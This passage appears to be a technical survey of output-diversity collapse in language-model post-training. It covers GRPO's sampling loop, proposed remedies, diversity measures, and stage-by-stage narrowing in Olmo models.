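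A KL penalty restores that pull, but GRPO can weaken the penalty. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) cites a result by Vojnovic and Yun on this. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient, β, by that standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and 0.33 when seven of eight are. The penalty therefore gets weaker relative to the reward as the model's success rate on a problem rises above half.

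### The sampling-and-update loop

Suppose a prompt has three correct answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, and wrong answers share the other 50%. In a GRPO group of eight responses, A appears 2.4 times on average, B 1.2 times and C 0.4 times. If four of the eight are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of +1, whichever answer it gives. Since A appears six times as often as C on average, training pushes it up six times as hard.

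Lochab and colleagues work this out for a simple policy that stores a separate number, called a logit, for each answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. When the policy samples an answer of probability p, the update changes that answer's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Since this happens with probability p, the expected change from the answer's own samples is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.05 for C.

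This curve peaks at p = 0.5, which might suggest that a dominant answer stops pulling ahead. Answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same value, 0.09. However, samples of the other answers move the logit too. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, and once we include every sample, the factor 1 − p cancels. The change in a correct answer's logit is then proportional to how many copies of it the group contains. For two correct answers y₁ and y₂, the expected change in log-odds is

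Δ log [π(y₁) / π(y₂)] = η · A⁺ · K · (π(y₁) − π(y₂))

where η is the step size, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response and K is the number of responses in the group. The change always favours the likelier answer, and a wider gap produces a larger change at the next step. With η = 0.1 in the example above, one update raises the odds of A over C from 6 to about 7.3.

The loop slows down very little as the model approaches full marks. If seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of only +0.38, but the total push on correct answers is 2.65, the same as when only one of the eight is correct. The total falls to zero once all eight are correct.

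Rare answers are also often missing from the sample. C is missing from 66% of groups, and an answer at 1% is missing from 92%. When a correct answer is missing, it earns no reward and loses probability to the correct answers that did appear. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below 1/K. A rare answer could in principle still appear and earn its reward, but a real run gives it few chances. Lochab and colleagues trained their language models for two epochs (passes through the training problems) with eight responses per problem each time, so an answer at 1% had about a 15% chance of appearing at all.

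With two visits per problem, the loop also has little time to run within any one problem. Much of the narrowing probably spreads between problems, because an update on one changes the strategies the model uses on others. The formula also depends on the kind of update. Hwang and Hwang also analyse natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to its effect on the distribution. Under their equations, this update would raise the logits of tied answers equally, so the odds between them would stay the same on average. A neural network trained with GRPO matches neither case exactly, so the simple policy is best treated as a guide to the direction of the effect.

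### A controlled experiment with three correct answers

Lochab and colleagues isolated the loop by training a policy with only 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so they could track every output's probability at every step. They set the starting probabilities of the correct outputs at three different ratios and ran GRPO for 300 steps, with five random seeds for each ratio.

When the starting ratio was 4:2:1, the initial favourite won in all five runs, and entropy among the correct outputs ended at 16% of its maximum. A milder ratio of 1.5:1.2:1 gave the same winner every time, with entropy at 32%. When the three outputs started level, the policy also collapsed in every run, but one output won three times and the other two won once each. Total probability on correct outputs stayed high throughout.

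The formula predicts that when answers start out equally likely, none gains on the others on average. But a small sample rarely contains equal numbers of each, and the loop amplifies this chance imbalance. Lochab and colleagues compare the process to drawing balls from an urn and adding more of whichever colours came out. A likelier answer usually wins, but early luck can decide the outcome when the probabilities are close. This could also explain the runs in which GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on 2 although the base model favoured 1.

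### Equal multiplication and missed answers

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse the same problem with the KL penalty included. In their model, a developer draws N responses from the base model, gives an estimated reward of 1 to each correct answer found, and leaves everything else at 0. The policy then moves to the exact optimum for those estimated rewards. They prove two propositions about this model and argue that the effects these describe jointly cause the collapse.

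One proposition, called selection bias, is that correct answers with higher probability are more likely to gain probability. An answer with probability p appears at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With N = 8, that is 94% for A, 73% for B and 34% for C.

The other, reinforcement bias, assumes that the developer has found every correct answer. Each answer's gain in probability is then proportional to its probability under the base model. Gai and colleagues say that this sharpens the distribution further, but their proof shows that the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it doesn't narrow the set of correct answers. If training removed all the errors in the example, their probability would move to the correct answers, and A, B and C would go from 30%, 15% and 5% to 60%, 30% and 10%. The gains of 30, 15 and 5 points are proportional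 to the starting values, as the proposition states, but A is still twice as likely as B and six times as likely as C. Gai and colleagues' measure of diversity would not change, because it covers only correct answers and adjusts for their total probability.

Selection bias narrows the correct set in this model because a correct answer missing from the sample gets the same reward as an error. Its odds relative to any correct answer in the sample fall by a factor of exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The model leaves out part of the loop that Lochab and colleagues describe. It gives an answer found five times the same reward as one found once, whereas in GRPO every copy adds to the push towards that answer.

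### Two ways to favour rarer correct answers

Both papers propose to change the rewards so that rarer correct answers receive more of the push. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) aims for equal probability on every correct answer. It leaves the total advantage of the correct responses unchanged but shares part of it out in inverse proportion to their probability. If n responses are correct, response i gets

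Aᵢ = n · A⁺ · [(1 − τ)/n + τ · vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ]

where vᵢ is the inverse of the response's probability and τ sets how much to redistribute. Lochab and colleagues used τ = 0.2. For two correct responses, one four times as likely as the other, the advantages become 0.88 and 1.12 times A⁺.

The researchers trained three models on 10,000 maths problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

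| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The largest single-benchmark gain the paper highlights is 10 points on AIME 2024 (a US competition exam), or three problems out of 30. On the larger DeepSeek model, a method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantages came within 0.2 points of UCPO on average Pass@64, although its Pass@1 was lower.

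Pass@64 measures variety only indirectly, because a model can raise it by solving more problems, each in only one way. Lochab and colleagues also measured the fraction of expressions in a correct solution that did not occur in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO, which is better evidence of varied solutions. The comparison doesn't include the models before training, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed.

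Gai and colleagues propose differential smoothing as a remedy. It subtracts a small multiple of a correct response's log-probability from its reward, which makes α negative in the exponent γ = 1 + α/β. With α = −β/2, for example, tied answers at 60%, 30% and 10% would end at 47%, 33% and 19%. For wrong responses, the method adds a multiple of the log-probability instead, which penalises improbable errors more heavily, because they want variety only among correct answers.

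Compared with GRPO, the method raised Pass@k by about 4% on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number. On maths benchmarks, it added 0.2 to 2.9 points to Pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points to Pass@64.

| Attempts per problem | GRPO minus base model | Differential smoothing minus base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
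| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

The GRPO-trained model falls behind the base model only after more than 2,000 attempts per problem, so the solutions it has lost by this measure were already very rare. Someone who asks a few dozen times would still do better with the trained model.

Both remedies treat low probability as a sign of an unusual solution, but a response's probability also falls with its length. On Countdown, Gai and colleagues multiplied the log-probability of a correct response by 0.03. By their published formula, a response with a log-probability of −100 would get an advantage 1.5 higher than one at −50, even if it just made the same argument in twice as many words.

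### Training on problems the model already solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, examine which training updates make a model's solutions less diverse. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model against an answer checker. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (Pass@256) is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise Pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the solution it already produces most often. By this standard, most updates in ordinary training are overtraining.

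The estimate is rough because a single success may be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 1% produces at least one success in 8% of groups of eight attempts, and its Pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. The argument is safer for problems that the model solves several times out of eight.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on MATH, a set of about 7,500 competition problems. Over the run, the share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. On two harder benchmarks, average Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while average Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The last three-quarters of training therefore reduced the range of problems the model could solve and barely improved its accuracy.

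They then restricted updates to problems with a particular number of successes among the eight responses. Training only on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. These runs used rewards of +1 and −1, which still update the model when all eight responses receive the same reward. GRPO would make no update on a problem with eight successes, so the experiment probably overstates how much GRPO narrows on fully solved problems. In the main comparison, GRPO still scored below the base model on Pass@256 on the MATH-500 test set, at 93.0% compared with 96.2%.

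After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but Pass@256 fell because it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much it could still add to Pass@k and drops those that could add little. It matched or exceeded the base model's Pass@256 on all four benchmarks but had lower Pass@1 than GRPO, for example 37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench. Stopping training early is simpler and recovers part of the loss. With one existing training method, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised Pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4%, compared with 80.9% for the base model. All of these results come from one training set and 7B-scale models.

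### Narrowing on problems that earned no reward

A problem that the model has never solved provides no reward signal under GRPO. If each problem had its own policy, the model would go on answering unsolved problems just as the base model does. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested this by treating the training run as one long series of samples. The paper counted the problems solved and the different final answers given so far, then compared these totals with those from the same number of base model samples. It used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with an easy and a medium set of maths problems.

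The models in training solved problems faster at first, but by the end, repeated sampling from the base model had solved more of the training problems. On problems still unsolved, the models in training had also produced fewer different answers than the base model. Song and colleagues conclude that concentrating on solved problems reduces variety on unsolved ones. This is direct evidence that narrowing spreads from one prompt to others, which the three-answer experiment could not show because it used only one prompt.

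Producing fewer distinct answers to unsolved problems matters because a model that keeps repeating the same few wrong answers is less likely to find the right one. The answers counted on these problems were all wrong, so having fewer of them is not a loss in itself.

### When the majority answer becomes the reference

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on problems without known answers. The model answers each problem several times, and a program rewards the responses that match the most frequent answer in the group. The model's current default becomes the reference answer. Because this grader rewards frequency regardless of quality, it narrows the model's outputs even without sampling noise.

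Hwang and Hwang study a smooth version in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average reward is 0.38, and the answers' advantages are +0.12, −0.08 and −0.18. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely, whichever of the three is correct. They prove that without enough counter-pressure, almost every starting policy converges to the answer that was most probable at the start. If that answer is wrong, the correct one can disappear from the samples, leaving a checker added later with no correct answer to reward.

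They also calculate how strong a second training term must be to prevent collapse when it pulls the policy towards equal probability on ten possible answers. With the smooth reward, only collapsed policies are stable if the term's strength is below 0.1, and only spread-out policies are stable above about 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. With TTRL's actual majority reward and groups of 16, the two limits are 0.36 and 0.77 for policies with one leading answer and the rest equally likely, so a strength that preserves variety under the smooth reward can fail under the majority reward.

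To prevent collapse, a bonus for rare answers added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation needs a strength above 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of responses per group. For 16 responses, the threshold is about 0.37. A bonus added after the division must be two to three times as strong. In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and raised Pass@32 but lowered Pass@1. A diversity incentive that treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer in the sample but can't make it the majority.

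### Beyond maths problems

The language-model experiments above used maths problems and number puzzles, where a program can easily identify correct answers. None trained on code or open-ended writing. The sampling loop needs only equal rewards and a small sample, so it should also operate when a judge passes every adequate coffee joke. It may even be stronger for jokes, because a maths problem may have a handful of solution methods, but there are thousands of passable jokes, and most of them would never appear in a group of eight.

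The remedies are harder to transfer because they rely on the grader to separate good answers from bad ones. A judge that grades jokes will make mistakes, and a method that gives extra reward to improbable passes would also reward improbable bad jokes that the judge wrongly passed. Developers would also need another measure of success, since Pass@64 is of little use for a prompt that the model can satisfy on its first attempt.

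The value of variety also depends on the task. Gai and colleagues added an entropy bonus to GRPO on four kinds of problem and compared the change in Pass@8 with the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem. Pass@8 fell by 9% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 solutions, and by 6% on maths problems, which averaged 3.7. It rose by 1% and 3.4% on two versions of Countdown, which averaged 6.5 and 15.7 solutions respectively. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that open-ended prompts would benefit more from variety than the maths benchmarks do.

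Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, studied a task closer to open-ended work. They trained a model to propose technical improvements, for example to recommender systems, and scored each proposal with a learned verifier that predicts its usefulness. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in the underlying methods changed by 18% to 29%, so a count of different words would have missed most of the narrowing.

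This verifier gave some families of methods higher scores than others, so the result can't show that the sampling loop operates outside maths. It does suggest that a more accurate grader wouldn't be enough to prevent narrowing. When Zou and colleagues used verifiers that ranked 55%, 67% and 83% of proposal pairs correctly, the most common family made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the proposals, respectively.

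## Measured narrowing in trained models, and how much the grader explains

How far a model has narrowed depends partly on the measure. The proposals in Zou and colleagues' experiment narrowed far more in method than in wording. In several other studies, two reasonable measures give opposite results.

### Measures of spread

Suppose a model gets the same request for a coffee joke eight times. It tells the police-report joke five times, the therapy joke twice and the gap-year joke once. The table shows how these answers score on five common measures.

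| Measure | Formula | Result for the eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct meanings in k samples | number of different jokes / k | 3/8, or 0.38 |
| Entropy over meanings | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0.90, the same as for about 2.5 equally common jokes |
| Collision probability | Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (k(k − 1)) | 22/56, or 0.39 |
| Average pairwise distance | mean of 1 − cos(e, e′) over all pairs | 0.36, if different jokes are 0.6 apart |
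| Pass@k | share of prompts with at least one good answer in k | 1, if any of the jokes is good |

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that tell joke i, cᵢ is the number that do, and e and e′ are the embedding vectors of two answers. Collision probability is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same.

A count of distinct meanings doesn't reflect how often each meaning appears. It would also be 3 if the model told the first joke six times and the others once each. The count also depends on which answers are treated as the same. In NoveltyBench, a benchmark that uses this count, a trained classifier makes that decision. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, report that this classifier is 79% accurate.

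Entropy and collision probability take account of how often each answer occurs, but they also depend on how answers are sorted into categories. If the categories are news topics, a hundred headlines about different scientific discoveries all count as science, so their entropy is zero. Collision probability also depends mainly on the most common answers. A model could lose fifty answers that each had a probability of 0.1%, and its collision probability would barely change.

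Pairwise distance doesn't require sorting answers into categories, but it is only as reliable as the encoder, which can place two opposite answers close together. Pass@k is a weak measure of variety because one correct answer among the k samples is enough to pass.

When the right proportions are known, researchers can compare the model with them. Zhang and colleagues' direct prompt produced California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%, so the probability that two answers match, called the collision probability, is about 0.905. If the user wants a random state, each of the 50 should appear 2% of the time, which gives a collision probability of 0.02. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides the model's collision probability by the target's to get a collision ratio, R, which is about 45 here. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below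 1 means it is too varied.

R compares only the amount of repetition. If everyone in a population named California and a model always named Texas, R would be 1. The KL divergence from the target p to the model q does register that difference, and the paper proves that it also limits the gap in repetition:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where C is the collision probability. A model that is close to the target by KL divergence must therefore have about the right amount of repetition, but the Texas example shows that the reverse is false. The choice of target can also be arguable. Equal proportions suit a request for a random state, but someone who just says "name a US state" hasn't asked for them.

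### Spread made of bad answers

Of the measures in the table, only pass@k takes quality into account. Suppose model A gives eight different responses to the joke request, of which three are working jokes and five are nonsense. Model B gives four different working jokes, twice each.

| Count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct responses out of 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Distinct good jokes out of 8 | 3 | 4 |
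| Distinct jokes as a share of good responses | 3 of 3 | 4 of 8 |

Model A looks more varied by the first and last counts, but model B is better for someone who wants several good jokes to choose from.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for the middle count, which it calls effective semantic diversity and defines as the number of distinct valid meanings divided by the number of samples. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports two numbers, validity and diversity. Validity is the total probability of all valid answers. Diversity is e^H / |V|, where H is the entropy among valid answers only and |V| is the number of valid answers that exist. Reporting the two separately avoids having to weigh variety against quality, but it only works when someone can list the valid answers.

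A score that combines validity and diversity can count invalid programs as diversity. Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise version for programs, in which a pair scores 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and behave identically, and 1 otherwise. A pair with one valid and one invalid program therefore counts as different. If 16 of 32 programs are invalid and the other 16 all do the same thing, 52% of the pairs count as different. A model whose 32 programs are all valid and split evenly between two behaviours gets the same score.

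Khoriaty and colleagues use a language model to filter out nonsense. They give a base model all but one of the responses to a prompt and measure how improbable the remaining one is, in bits per byte of text. They then multiply this by a coherence factor, which is lower when the responses are improbable on their own. With Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, random noise scored 0.05 and a set of near-identical responses scored 0.09, both low as intended. But a set built from a few scrambled templates scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for a coherent set. The coherence factor also measures typicality, so it lowers the scores of good responses with unconventional wording.

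### From base model to final model

Research on this question often starts from a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues. Shypula and colleagues report that Kirk's team fine-tuned 7B models to summarise text, then trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that outputs varied less after PPO in both wording and embeddings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that variety fell both within and across prompts, but that the study found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

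Open models with published checkpoints now let researchers compare models across training stages. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts from the OLMo-2-7B base model and from its checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Their score fell at every stage.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a less regular pattern in the successor model, Olmo 3. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7B parameters on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models were trained on a wider range of sources, and the RL-Zero models were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.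 The table gives the change in average pairwise distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the steeper early drop in Think to its two teachers. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the teachers' effect, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint. Instruct's figure of −38 therefore combines a large loss with a partial recovery. Liu found no loss of diversity in supervised fine-tuning and a large loss in DPO, so no single stage is always responsible.

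The models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge preferred Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety on this task but won only about half of its comparisons, so it had learned little about story writing that could have reduced its variety.

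Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the calculation with correct responses only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57% to 64% on maths and, on two programming tests, 38% for MBPP (short problems) and less than 10% for HumanEval. These figures are approximate because the calculation needs at least two correct responses to a problem, which the base model produces less often and probably on easier problems.

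Repeated attempts help a narrow model less. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think 93%, but every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had only 7 points left to gain, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think version gained 7.

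All these figures describe only final answers, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring. A Think model that gave the same short answer sixteen times would look fully collapsed, even if its reasoning differed each time.

### Defaults that persist across prompts

Character names are easy to count. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages, with 88,919 named characters. Without any countermeasure, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the same rate as if the names came from a list of 14 equally common ones. Banning the most frequent names shifted the repetition to other names, so the repetition doesn't depend on a few particular names. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made no difference.

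A narrow default does little harm if users can override it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether training also makes the default harder to override. It uses "default collapse" for responses that concentrate on one perspective when the prompt is neutral, and "steerability" for a model's ability to take a perspective when told to.

Each of their questions describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of the model towards each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1.

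Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' defaults within a small part of the first pass through the data. The models then chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had left out of training. The change also carried over to answers in the models' own words, although training had used only multiple-choice questions.

Steerability also declined. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to take each side. The models started out highly steerable, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. The decline came later in free-form answers, and some checkpoints could still argue for the opposing side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

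Dierking and colleagues then asked the models only to identify which option matched a given perspective. The models also failed this test on most of the questions where steering had failed, so they were usually failing to identify the right answer, rather than identifying it and refusing to give it. The final Llama checkpoints scored near zero on both steering and recognition, but a short round of training on recognition questions raised both scores above 90% and left the trained default mostly in place. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery in steering may be due to the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt.

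The experiment is deliberately one-sided, with every training example in the standard runs favouring the same side. Ordinary post-training mixes many goals and rarely pushes this hard on one value. To imitate disagreement among labellers, Dierking and colleagues also flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions in some reinforcement learning runs. The experiment's results do separate two losses that a count of default answers would combine. A model that always tells the police-report joke may still be able to tell a different one on request, or it may have lost that ability.

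### Evidence of too much variety, and of useful variety

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested four instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt paired a question with a demographic profile, and the paper compared the model's answers with those of at least 60 respondents who matched the profile. Three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too narrow. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1.

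On programming problems, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. But the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of Qwen's extra variety may come from wrong answers.

After about 3,000 survey responses of supervised fine-tuning, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1. Smaller amounts could make things worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it came back down. The paper explains such changes by splitting the expected ratio into parts:

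E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ pₐbₐ) / C(p)

Here pₐ is the target probability of answer a, and bₐ is the model's average error on it over repeated training runs. Variance between runs always increases repetition. For example, if the target is 50–50 and two runs give 60–40 and 40–60, their average matches the target, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can be negative, typically when a model starts with its probability spread too thinly, which is how a model can end up too varied. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow outputs when its data represent the target well. Data from two teachers, like Think's, represent a much narrower target.

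Shypula and colleagues challenge the standard account in a different way. They asked models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, including the Tülu versions, to write stories and 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. They treated two valid programs as having the same meaning if their outputs matched on all of those inputs.

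| Change from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | −1.20 | +3.60 |
| Difference in content, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | +2.76 |

These effect sizes are in standard deviations, and anything beyond 0.8 counts as large. Measures of content variety that ignored quality fell, while the measure that combined variety with quality rose. Models trained on preferences produced more duplicates among their valid programs, but they scored higher overall because far more of their programs worked.

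Karouzos and colleagues also found fewer errors and less variety among the outputs without errors. The two studies disagree mainly about what to count. Neither result for useful variety is entirely reliable, because a program can count as valid without doing anything worthwhile, and the pairwise score can rise when broken programs become working copies of one another.

For stories, a pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the difference in content, so quality strongly affects the score. If average quality rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while the difference in content fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the score would rise from 0.15 to about 0.26. An AI judge gave the quality ratings, and any bias towards the style of preference-tuned models would inflate the gain.

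### Rival causes of the narrowing

**Supervised fine-tuning data.** Hamilton and Mimno, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The model could have copied this default from the data without a grader favouring it. In Olmo 3 Think, supervised fine-tuning also narrowed outputs far more than either later stage did.

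**Chat templates.** Instruction-tuned models usually receive requests inside a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with and without the template, so the weights and the grader used in training stayed the same. Across five models and nine tasks, outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one story task, removing the template raised the average pairwise distance between outputs from 0.20 to 0.38. In another test, 1,024 requests for a random news headline produced mostly science stories with the template and a wide range of topics without it.

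Yun and colleagues did not restrict these measures to good answers, and the plain prompt lowered accuracy. A Llama 3.2 3B model that they fine-tuned with the template scored 39% on GSM8K when prompted with it and 24% without it. A version trained and prompted without any template scored 44%. Its explanations of everyday questions were also more varied than the templated version's (0.59 against 0.46), but its stories were only slightly more varied on two of three tasks. Some of the variety in the first comparison may therefore come from prompting a model in a format it wasn't trained on.

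Templates also complicate comparisons between training stages. A base model normally runs without one, so differences between it and its chat version can come from the prompt as well as the weights. Other features of the format seem to matter less. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning, accuracy on the six tasks with checkable answers fell by 8% to 32%, but variety stayed almost the same.

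Sampling at a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At 0.6, three one-token answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% come up 73%, 23% and 4% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every checkpoint, so temperature alone can't explain why outputs were narrower at one training stage than another, although it may have changed the size of the gap.

Raising the temperature does not simply restore the lost variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues completed responses from different possible next tokens and had an AI judge assess the results. They found good and bad continuations mixed far down the ranking, so any cutoff that admits more good tokens also admits bad ones. A stricter cutoff loses good continuations, and the losses multiply over a long response. If it keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the good responses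 remain reachable. Yun and colleagues found that a higher temperature increased variety less with the chat template than without it. Decoding settings limit how much variety a user can recover, but they don't explain why the model's distribution is so uneven.

When the KL penalty is weak, training can turn a slight preference into a near-certain choice. Dierking and colleagues varied the strength of regularisation towards the starting model in both DPO and reinforcement learning, keeping the number of training steps fixed, and found that models lost more steerability when regularisation was weaker. The labels did not change, so this is good evidence that the strength of optimisation matters. Their supervised fine-tuning runs, which used neither a reward nor a KL penalty, also collapsed, so neither is necessary for the effect.

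### Experiments that change only the grader

The paired runs by Dierking and colleagues come closest to isolating the grader's effect. For each dimension, they trained two copies of the same starting model on the same questions with the same algorithm, changing only which answer was preferred. The copies developed opposite defaults, even where this meant reversing the starting model's leaning.

In the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers calculated the expected reward exactly over the two possible answers instead of sampling them, so the sampling loop can't have caused the collapse. A reward that scored both answers equally would not have moved the model towards either one, and the KL penalty would have kept the model where it started. The preference in the labels therefore explains essentially all of the collapse in this setting. But that preference was for one set of values, and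 the labels were unanimous except in the runs where the researchers had flipped some of them. The result shows that a grader's preference can determine the default, but it doesn't show that a weak preference for familiar text does so in practice.

In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, changing the reward restored variety in many runs, even though the original reward had treated the two numbers equally. A new reward can therefore compensate for narrowing that the old one didn't cause. A recovery in variety after a change of grader is evidence against the old grader only if the change removed a preference and added no incentive for variety.

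The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models allow a rougher comparison, because they share a base model and differ in their rewards. Karouzos and colleagues found that the model with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and the models with code rewards kept 88%. On programming tasks alone, training with code rewards preserved 90% of the variety and training with general rewards preserved 100%. They conclude that more specific rewards narrow a model more. But each reward came with its own training prompts, which could explain some or all of the difference.

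In the Instruct line, 28 of the 66 points lost, or 42%, came at the two stages that use preferences or rewards. In the Think line, the changes at those stages cancelled out. Graders could explain more of the loss than these figures show, because supervised fine-tuning can pass on the effects of earlier graders. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, had gone through reinforcement learning with answer checks and reward models, so its narrower habits would appear in Think's figures as a loss from fine-tuning data. The preference and reward stages also come late, when there is less variety left to remove.

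None of these studies trained the same policy against two graders that differed only in how much they favoured typical text. The HelpSteer regression suggests that human ratings favour typical text, and the closed-form solution shows how training could amplify that preference. But neither these nor the stage-by-stage results show how much of the measured narrowing the preference causes.

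## Convergence across models and model generations

Models from different developers can also settle on similar answers, and one group has measured the similarity across dozens of models.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used GPT-4o to search WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, for requests with more than one valid answer. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended queries, of which about 58% ask for creative content and 15% for help with brainstorming.

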